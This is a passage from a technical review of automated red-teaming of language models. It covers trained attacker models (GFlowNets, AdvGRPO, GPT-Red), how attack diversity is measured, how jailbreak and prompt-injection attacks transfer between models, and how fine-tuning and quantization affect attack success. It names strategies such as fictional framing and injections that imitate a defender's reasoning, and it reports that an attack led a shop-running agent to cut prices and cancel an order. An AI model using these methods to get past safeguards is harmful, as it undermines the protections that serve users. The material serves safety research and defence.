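Here Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If there were only three prompts, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, a GFlowNet should write them 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the time. An attacker trained to maximize reward might write only the first.

The training minimizes a quantity called the trajectory balance loss:

L(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

There are too many possible prompts to add up all their rewards, so training also adjusts an estimate of the total, Z. Each update makes a prompt more probable if the attacker writes it less often than its reward warrants, and less probable if the attacker writes it too often, even if the prompt always succeeds. Ordinary reward maximization doesn't correct for how often the attacker writes a prompt.

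Lee and colleagues compute a toxicity reward by raising the toxicity score to the power 1/β, then multiply it by a factor that favors natural-sounding text. Here β is a temperature, not the KL weight. With a β of 1, a prompt that scores 0.9 gets twice the toxicity reward of one that scores 0.45. With a β of 0.1, it gets 1,024 times as much, and the GFlowNet again concentrates on the best prompts.

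The researchers found it hard to choose a β that gave both success and variety, so they added a second stage. The program saves the first-stage prompts that are sufficiently toxic and natural, then trains a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them all equally. On Gemma 2B, the success rate was 11.6% after the first stage and 85.2% after the second. The second stage took about two hours in a similar run on Llama 2. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 98.5% by writing almost identical prompts, which failed every time on nine of ten other models.

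GFlowNets can collapse too. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, give two reasons: a poor estimate of Z makes training unstable, and toxicity classifiers often give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, which can trap the attacker in writing nonsense. Their method avoids Z by comparing two prompts at a time:

L(x₁, x₂) = [log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

If one prompt has three times the reward of another, the attacker should write it three times as often, whatever the value of Z. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to prompts containing very improbable words.

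Kwon and colleagues trained several attackers against a small Qwen model and sampled 1,024 prompts from each. They counted unique attacks by clustering the embeddings of the successful prompts. PPO in the table is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Attacker | ASR | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

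Three of the attackers have almost the same success rate, but their counts of unique attacks range from 3 to 134. In a separate test of the components, replacing the original naturalness factor with the check for improbable words raised the count from 14 to 67. Adding pairwise comparison raised it to 108, and ignoring near-ties raised it to 121. The check, which keeps out gibberish, therefore mattered at least as much as the new loss.

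However, these attackers choose their own goals, so many of the 134 clusters could differ in subject rather than strategy. *Active Attacks* (2025) combines GFlowNets with another remedy, periodically retraining the target so that old attacks stop working.

### AdvGRPO

Mode collapse can also occur when the attacker receives a specific goal. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, trained such attackers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each goal, the attacker writes a group of prompts, and each prompt gets an advantage of

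Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 prompts succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the successful prompts more probable, whether they use four strategies or one. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not push an attacker with one reliable strategy to try another.

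The AdvGRPO system uses a more detailed reward. GPT-4.1 scores the target's answer for relevance, harm and detail, and scores the prompt for coherence, faithfulness to the goal and use of the requested strategy. AdvGRPO calculates an advantage for each type of score and then combines the advantages, so that a score with little variation still affects the result.

Training made the attackers much more successful. Against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate rose from 33.0% to 79.5% with a single prompt per goal, and from 60.0% to 91.0% when it could adapt its prompts over several turns. Models stripped of their safety training but not trained to attack did much worse, which suggests that being willing to attack isn't enough to make a model good at it.

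Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained attackers and defenders together, updating them in turn. When both started untrained, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Joint training then cut the defender's failure rate from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a set of human-written jailbreaks. They suggest that the attacker's narrow range of strategies may have left the defender unprepared for other kinds of attack.

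The attackers had settled mostly on fictional framing, often a request for help with a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two remedies that keep the choice of words more random. One was an entropy bonus. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rebalances the updates that raise and lower randomness. They trained one attacker with each remedy and one with neither, and sampled eight attacks per goal:

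| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased measured variety but lowered the success rate by about ten points. Most of the added variety was superficial. The attacker wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but still placed the request in a fictional or professional setting. With a slightly larger bonus, the prompts became incoherent.

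Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward should favor varied strategies rather than varied wording. Song and colleagues later built this kind of reward into CoFiBreak, which gives an attack a higher reward if its strategy is rare in the rest of its GRPO group.

### Tava's runs and Attack Diversity Retention

The AdvGRPO comparison has no untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, another Microsoft study, measures this with Attack Diversity Retention (ADR):

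ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the mean cosine distance between the valid attacks that the attacker writes for goal b after u updates, and d_b(0) is the same distance for the untrained attacker. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. ADR compares only attacks on the same goal.

Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, together. Each round has four steps:

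1. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 goals. The defender answers them, and a classifier marks each attack as a success or failure.
2. A GRPO update rewards the attacker only for success.
3. The updated attacker writes new attacks and receives a second update.
4. The defender trains on up to 64 successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to its harmful answer. It also trains on 32 harmless requests, learning to prefer an answer to a refusal.

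The attacker's instructions name no strategies. Tava also limited the size of the updates and corrected a known bias toward long outputs, to make unstable training a less likely cause of any narrowing.

After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals outside the training set. Tava tested them on the original defender, so changes in the defender couldn't affect the success rate. Before training, he set a criterion for reduced diversity: ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker had to remain effective. There were three runs, with a check every four rounds:

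| Round | Run | ADR (95% interval) | ADR at similar lengths | Success on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.29 | 42% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.86 | 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | 0.99 | 35% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.755 | 92% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.89 | 38% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | 0.99 | 58% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 85% |
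| 12 | 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 58% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 77% |

After 12 rounds, or 24 attacker updates, all three runs met the criterion. Success on the first attempt started at 4% or less and ended far higher, although in Run 1 it fell slightly after round 8, by two of the 26 goals.

Variety rose before it fell in Runs 1 and 2. In Run 1, ADR reached 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Run 3 began near 1 and then declined. ADR first fell below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates. One possible explanation for the early rise is that the first updates disrupt the untrained attacker's usual patterns before any new strategy becomes dominant, but Tava didn't test this.

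Tava ended training for budget reasons, but only after seeing that the intervals for all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22. ADR fluctuates, so stopping at a low point can exaggerate a decline. In Run 1, ADR had climbed from 0.66 to 0.83 in two updates before falling again. The final checks used newly sampled attacks, but from the same attackers and for the same goals, so they don't remove this bias.

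The attacks also became longer, by 16% in Run 2 and to about twice their original length in the other runs. Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, even before training. Among attacks of similar length, the final ADR was 0.68 to 0.72, a loss of about 30% of the original spread rather than almost 40%. The intervals for these figures stay below 1 but extend above 0.75, so there is good evidence that the attacks became less varied on these goals, but weaker evidence that they lost more than a quarter of their spread.

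The mix of successful strategies also changed. Hypothetical and fictional framing rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while requests for the content in another format fell from 53% to 16%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw a shift toward fiction. ADR doesn't show whether an attacker has settled on a single strategy. At the last update, Runs 1 and 3 had almost the same ADR, 0.64 and 0.62, but the most common strategy made up 79% of successes in Run 1 and only 32% in Run 3. The strategy labels are rough because a program assigned each attack to the closest of seven descriptions, even if the attack combined several strategies.

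Tava presents the experiment as a reproduction of AdvGRPO's loss of diversity, but AdvGRPO also rewards the wording of the prompt, tells the attacker what strategy to use and trains the defender with GRPO. Finding the same narrowing despite these differences suggests that it doesn't depend on the exact training setup. But Tava ran no comparison with a fixed defender, so the runs can't show whether training the two models together speeds up or slows the narrowing.

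### GPT-Red

OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, trains against many defenders. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it from GPT-5.5 with about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It mainly writes prompt injections, although its training also includes jailbreaks.

Its training is a form of self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn from competing with each other:

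1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and an attacker's objective, such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender, using a tool that returns the defender's response and feedback from judges. It then submits a final attack.
3. Automated checks decide whether the final attack is valid. If not, GPT-Red's reward is zero.
4. The defender works on the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its objective, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
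5. Both models receive an update.

The validity checks prevent GPT-Red from winning in ways that a real attacker couldn't. In a prompt injection through outside content, it is allowed to change only one tool response (such as the text of a web page) or a few unprotected files. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or format.

Jailbreaks need different rules, because the attacker plays the user and tries to obtain forbidden help. A scoring guide rates how close the model's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. One filter rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a change such as translation. Another filter rejects conversations that don't resemble those of real users.

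In smaller experiments on prompt injection, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker made simple attempts to override instructions early on and later wrote text that imitated the defender's own reasoning. Later versions of the attacker were generally better against both early and late defenders, so the attacker was not just adapting to its latest opponent.

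Attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders with different strengths encouraged the attacker to look for each model's weaknesses. If no single attack works on all the defenders, an attacker that always repeats the same attack loses reward.

Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then trying the attacks that succeeded on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that GPT-Red had adapted them to particular models. But this is only indirect evidence of variety, since an attacker could use a different strategy for each model and still use the same one every time it attacks that model. They also saw varied attacks within the same task, but judged this by inspection.

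GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. In scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, it succeeded more often than human red teamers and than GPT-5.5 with the same tools. It also got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price, order an expensive item to sell for 50 cents, and cancel a customer's order. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to make GPT-5.6 more robust.

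### Unseen goals and when to stop training

An attacker's success on new goals can peak before its success on the training goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to pursue any attack goal that a user describes in ordinary language. For each goal, a larger model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a scoring guide for the judge, so the attacker can train on goals that have no specialized classifier.

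The attacker that did best in validation succeeded on 85% of attempts at the goals it had trained on, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new goals, many related to software security, it succeeded on 29%, compared with 21% for the untrained model. The gap between 85% and 29% overstates how much skill the attacker lost on new goals, because a language model judged success on the training goals and fixed programs judged success on the new ones. For some new goals, the success rate was zero because the larger model's instructions no longer matched what the program checked.

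Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, but for some new goals it peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the attacker began to overfit after the first pass. They chose their main attacker by its results on the training goals, and another version had a higher success rate on the new goals, 37.8%. Rewarding diversity sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed.

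A single score at the end of training can't reveal an earlier peak. In Tava's first run, the attacker had a higher success rate and ADR at round 8 than at round 12, though the differences are small. A developer with results from several points in training could keep the earlier attacker or use attacks from both rounds. Allowing many attempts per goal can hide such a difference. By the last update in each of Tava's runs, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on every goal, so this success rate could not have risen further.

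Success curves are harder to interpret when the defender is also learning. In Tava's runs, the median success rate against the current defender was 40% over the last three training updates. At the last update, 58% to 81% of first attempts against the original defender succeeded. The goals differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a defender that has learned to resist would produce such a gap. A flat curve could mean that neither model is improving or that both are improving at the same rate. Regular tests against a fixed defender, like Tava's, can distinguish these cases.

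## Whether attacks found on one model work on another

The prompts an attacker produces against one model may also work on models it has never tried. A replay test measures this by sending the prompts unchanged to a new target. The attacker gets no feedback from that target, so a replay corresponds to no-box access.

Testing whether a fixed collection of attacks, such as a benchmark or a published list of jailbreaks, threatens a particular model requires replaying those attacks on it. Running the attacker again from the start doesn't test this. MAD-MAX did well on both GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, but it generated new prompts for each, so its results don't show whether any single prompt works on both. The Adaptive Instruction Composition tests moved a learned policy to a second model, which also differs from a replay because the attacker still generates new prompts.

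### What a transfer rate counts

A transfer rate depends heavily on its denominator. Suppose an attacker writes 200 prompts, and 50 of them work on model A. A replay of all 200 on model B finds 30 successes, including 20 of the 50 that worked on A. The same results give three different rates:

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on B, out of all attacks | 30/200 | 15% |
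| Successes on both models, out of all attacks | 20/200 | 10% |
| Successes on both models, out of successes on A | 20/50 | 40% |

The 40% figure is closest to what most people mean by transfer, but it excludes the ten prompts that failed on A and worked on B. It also depends on direction. From B to A, the rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%, because fewer attacks work on B. Attacks can therefore seem to transfer better from a robust model to a weak one than the other way round, even though the overlap is the same.

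Papers don't always describe the denominator of their transfer rate accurately. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the proportion of successful jailbreaks that carry over from large models to small ones, but its formula divides by the total number of goals. If the attacks fail on the large model for half the goals, the rate can't exceed 50%, even if all the others transfer.

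### Universal suffixes

Much of the interest in transfer goes back to the paper that introduced GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, optimized strings of characters on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, using 25 harmful requests. They then appended the same strings, called suffixes, to 388 other requests and sent them to commercial models:

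| Target | Plain request | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Attacks transferred to most of these models at substantial rates, but the highest rates come from counting an attack as successful if any of the four suffixes worked on a request. This nearly doubles the rate for GPT-3.5. The criterion for PaLM 2 was even looser, because an attack counted as successful if any of eight answers was harmful.

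Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the procedure on 13 open models. They measured how much the suffix raised the success rate above that of the plain request, so that a model that answers harmful requests anyway wouldn't count as transfer. Suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco raised the success rate on some models, such as MPT-7B, but the average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling. All three had undergone preference training for safety, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Models that had only been trained to imitate good answers were generally easier to break.

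Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict the earlier ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they dispute only the claim that such suffixes work on language models in general.

They also optimized suffixes directly on the preference-trained models. These didn't transfer consistently either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But some barely worked even on the model they were optimized on. For example, suffixes optimized on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only four percentage points. The inconsistent results on other models could therefore come from weak attacks, poor transfer, or both.

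### Attack strength and model similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured how strong each attack was on its source model before testing whether it transferred to others. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. They then sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, for a total of about two million answers. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT rubric.

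From the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ that a prompt receives on a model, they calculate

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of s₁ to s₁₀

A prompt counts as working on a target if its highest score there is at least 0.5. So a prompt with nine scores of 0 and one of 0.6 counts as working, but its strength is only 0.06.

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both of them 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded their activations at the last token, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of the models is

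(neighbor pairs found in both models) / (neighbor pairs found in at least one)

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbors for every instruction, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The instructions are harmless so that the measure doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

The last step tests whether a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target, as measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROCs from both directions, with each model serving once as the source.

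Strength was a better predictor when the two models were more similar, and no highly similar pair had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had high AUROCs, so low similarity doesn't rule out transfer. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 distinct pairs, four of which are of models from the same family.

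AUROC measures how well results on the source model rank the attacks, not how many of them transfer. If only 1% of prompts work on a target, and they are the strongest 1% on the source, the AUROC is 1 even though almost nothing transfers. Some of the predictive power probably comes from the requests, since any model is more likely to answer a mild one. Comparing only prompts for the same request would remove that effect.

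Similarity could also reflect shared training data rather than cause transfer. Angell and colleagues tested this by changing the similarity between models from different families, and transfer changed with it. This suggests that similarity itself has some effect on transfer.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, searched models' internal activations for predictors of whether a suffix transfers. They generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 requests on four open models, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. They mainly used the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Suffixes generated for other requests were more likely to work on requests that activated this direction weakly, and the suffixes that transferred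 tended to shift activations away from it. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success.

Those results concern transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models and found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B, which is easier to attack, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

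Jailbreak prompts often transfer between language models, but in two earlier studies, jailbreak images failed to transfer between models that read both images and text. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference arises because attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations usually can't.

Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently. The output of the first is

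f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers and w is a list of weights. The second network uses Q⁻¹φ(x) in place of φ(x) and Qᵀw in place of w, where Q is a table that mixes or rearranges the numbers. The two changes cancel out, so the outputs match.

A change to the input x has the same effect on both networks because they respond identically to every input. If the attack instead adds δ to the internal numbers, the output changes by w · δ in the first network and by w · Qδ in the second. For example, if the first network stores a feature in its first number and the second network stores it in its second number, an attack that raises the first number changes only the first network's output.

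If Q is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to move the second network's output away from the attacker's goal as toward it. For the attack that does the most damage to the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, ignoring direction, is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first. With H = 4,096 internal numbers, that is 1.2%.

The experiments broadly fit this account. Gupta and colleagues attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are lists of optimized numbers that enter the model in place of words. Some soft prompts broke the model they were optimized on, though results varied a lot between runs. They mostly had no effect on other models with representations of the same size, except within a group of models fine-tuned from the same original, where they did transfer. Text suffixes optimized on two vision-language models at a time succeeded on the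 other 14 models at rates from 0% to 100%.

The two studies define similarity differently, which is why this result seems to conflict with the finding that similar representations help text prompts transfer. Angell and colleagues compare lists of neighbors, which stay the same if all of a model's representations are rotated together. Two networks that differ only by a rotation would be perfectly similar by that measure, yet attacks on their representations would rarely transfer. The proof also assumes that both networks respond identically to every input, which separately trained models don't. The neighbor measure may indicate how close two real models come to responding identically.

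### CoFiBreak's replays

PAIR, TAP and most of their successors attack through text, so their prompts can transfer in principle. How often they do varies greatly with the target. Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak against Llama 3.1 8B and replayed its attacks on four commercial models from 2025 and 2026. Each attack is a script of several user messages, which stay the same whatever the target replies. The table shows results on 159 HarmBench goals, with SEMA, the attacker trained only for success, as a comparison:

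| Target | CoFiBreak, first try | CoFiBreak, any of ten | SEMA, first try | SEMA, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 68.6% | 98.1% | 70.6% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.8% | 98.7% | 79.8% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 89.9% | 47.8% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 52.8% | 6.3% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 35.2% | 5.7% | 23.3% |

Both attackers did at least as well on GPT-4.1-mini as on the model they had trained against. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini were far more resistant, but CoFiBreak still succeeded on a third to a half of the goals within ten tries, without feedback from the target. On AdvBench, with a different judge, it succeeded on 71.0% of goals against Claude and 20.0% against GPT-5-mini. The gap between two targets therefore depends on the goals and the judge as well as the models.

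These rates count every goal, including those where the attack failed on Llama. This hardly matters with ten tries, because nearly all goals had at least one success on Llama, but it matters more with a single try. On AdvBench, CoFiBreak's first try worked on 82.7% of goals on Llama and 27.9% on Claude. Depending on how much these two sets of goals overlap, from 13% to 34% of its successes on Llama could have worked on Claude as well.

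### Replays from a prompt-injection competition

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks written by people. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and code for AI agents to read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final answer. About 272,000 attempts on 13 models produced 8,648 successes.

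The organizers picked 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. They sent each one once to all 13 models and two others, but left out the scenarios with screenshots for text-only models. During the competition, 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded, compared with 45% of the replayed attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 0.5% and 2.5%. The replay rates are higher because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model.

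How often attacks transferred varied widely between models. Of the 44 attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the 276 attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but 25% to 64% of them worked on the more vulnerable models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that succeed on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that some attacks are stronger than others, and one strong enough to work on the most robust model will usually work on less robust ones, whatever kind of weakness it exploits. The scenarios may also contribute. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and if those were easier for attackers in general, attacks from them would do well on every model. Participants could also adapt an attack from one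 model to another, so the model listed as the source isn't always the one the attack was first devised for.

Many attacks failed when replayed on the model they were found on, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If an attack works only half the time on its original model, a 45% transfer rate is nearly as high as anyone could expect from a single try. Each model's overall rate also includes attacks found on the model itself. Claude Opus 4.5's 2.5% rate is about 67 successes, and if half of the 44 attacks found on it worked again, they make up about a third of that total.

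Defenders can benefit when attacks transfer from stronger to weaker models. Cai and colleagues built a safeguard that first sends each prompt to a very small model and has a classifier check several of its draft answers. If too many are unsafe, the safeguard blocks the prompt from reaching the main model. Jailbreaks written for large models often led to at least a few unsafe drafts, while harmless prompts almost never did. On average, the safeguard missed fewer attacks than the same classifier did when it read only the prompt.

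### Whether varied attacks transfer better

A varied set of attacks can be more likely to break a new model even if no single attack in it is more likely to transfer. Suppose each of ten strategies works on 30% of models, independently of the others. Using one strategy ten times will break 30% of models, while using each strategy once will break 97%. The average transfer rate per attack is 30% in both cases.

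When an attacker relies on one narrow strategy, whether its attacks work on other models depends largely on the strategy. In Lee and colleagues' tests, an attacker that wrote almost identical prompts failed every time on nine of ten other models. But one participant in the prompt-injection competition wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. In GPT-Red's test with nine defenders, attacks did not always transfer, but the test didn't compare more and less varied sets of attacks.

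Song and colleagues' results for ten attackers also show no clear link between an attacker's success on Claude Opus 4.6 and either its diversity or its success on Llama 3.1 8B. On HarmBench, ten-try success on Claude has a rank correlation of about 0.4 with diversity and a correlation of about 0.5 with ten-try success on Llama. With only ten attackers, chance could explain both. TROJail had the highest diversity score but succeeded on 15.1% of goals on Claude, fewer than SEMA, which had one of the lowest diversity scores. ADV-LLM succeeded on 95.0% of goals on Llama but only 3.1% on Claude.

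The comparison between CoFiBreak and SEMA is the closest to a fair one, because their HarmBench success rates on Llama are nearly the same and CoFiBreak's attacks are about 1.8 times as varied. On HarmBench, CoFiBreak did much better than SEMA on Claude, somewhat better on GPT-5-mini, and about the same on the other models. On AdvBench, CoFiBreak again did much better on Claude (71.0% vs. 24.4%) but worse on GPT-5-mini (20.0% vs. 26.9%).

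CoFiBreak also led on Claude on the first try, by 27.9% to 4.4% on AdvBench, so variety across ten tries can't explain all of its lead. The diversity reward may have led it to strategies that work better on Claude, but the two attackers came from separate training runs, so other differences could also be responsible.

None of these replay studies varies diversity while holding attack strength fixed. Song and colleagues trained versions of CoFiBreak that could be used for such a test. Removing the reward for varied content cut diversity from 0.26 to 0.18 and left the five-try success rate on Llama at 93.3%, although first-try success fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. They compared these versions only on Llama, the model used in training. Replaying attacks from both versions on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5-mini, with the attacks matched for strength on Llama, would test the effect of diversity more directly.

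## Attack success before and after ordinary fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned for a task such as summarizing documents keeps most of what the original model learned, so attacks that work on the original may still work on it. Fine-tuning may also make the model easier or harder to attack. In most before-and-after tests, models gave harmful answers more often after fine-tuning. The reported increases range from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, partly because the tests measure different things.

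### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Some studies measure how often a model answers a plainly worded harmful request, while others measure how often a jailbreak succeeds. Both kinds of study describe their results as a loss of safety, but one rate can change without the other changing.

Suppose a model answers 2 of 100 plain harmful requests before fine-tuning and 20 after, while TAP succeeds on 90 before and 92 after. Success with plain requests rises tenfold, but TAP's success rate barely changes because it was already close to its maximum. A tuned model might also still refuse every plain request but comply more often with role-play attacks, and a test that uses only plain requests would miss that change.

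The plain-request rate also helps explain the jailbreak rate, since an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for goals the model answers anyway. In the example, TAP adds 88 goals to the plain-request total before tuning and 72 afterwards. Jailbreaks don't work better on the tuned model, which is less safe because it answers more plain requests.

### The first tests

The best-known early evidence for ordinary fine-tuning comes from plain requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on two general-purpose sets of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Each model went through the data once. The team then sent it 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table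 shows the share of answers with the worst score:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The same model has different starting rates across datasets because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the team used both before and after training. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst-affected categories. Training Llama 2 with a higher learning rate or smaller batches generally increased the harm.

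Adding safety examples to the training data helped only partly. With 250, 500 and 1,000 such examples mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, still more than three times the original 5.5%.

People can also deliberately remove safeguards by fine-tuning a model, as Qi and colleagues showed. *TamperBench* (2026) tests models against both such tampering and benign fine-tuning.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, measured jailbreaks instead. They took fine-tuned models published by others and ran TAP from scratch on each one, with 50 goals and GPT-4o as both attacker and judge. TAP succeeded on 64% of goals with Llama 3.1 8B and on 100% with two models derived from it. With Llama 3 8B, the rate was 62% for the original, 68% for a version tuned to write database queries, and 100% for three other versions.

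The large increases are well beyond chance, but they are hard to attribute to ordinary fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues didn't train the models themselves, so they had no control over the data, and some developers may have wanted fewer refusals. The increase for the database model is only three goals. Three of the six original models also had success rates of 98% or 100%, which left almost no room for an increase. The study compares a 60% rate for CodeLlama, a programming model, with 48% for Llama 2's chat version. But CodeLlama derives from the version of Llama 2 without chat training, so it never had the chat version's safeguards.

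### Quantization

The same study tested quantization, which stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Developers often quantize a model when they deploy it, so testers can easily confuse the effects of quantization and fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
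| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

Storing weights in 2 bits made all three models much easier to jailbreak. The results give only weak support for Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that moderate quantization may make a model more robust. An 8-bit copy should be closer to the original than a 4-bit copy, yet for all three models the attack success rate on the 8-bit copy was further from the original's. The quantized models also ran on a different computer from the originals, so differences in software or settings could have affected the results.

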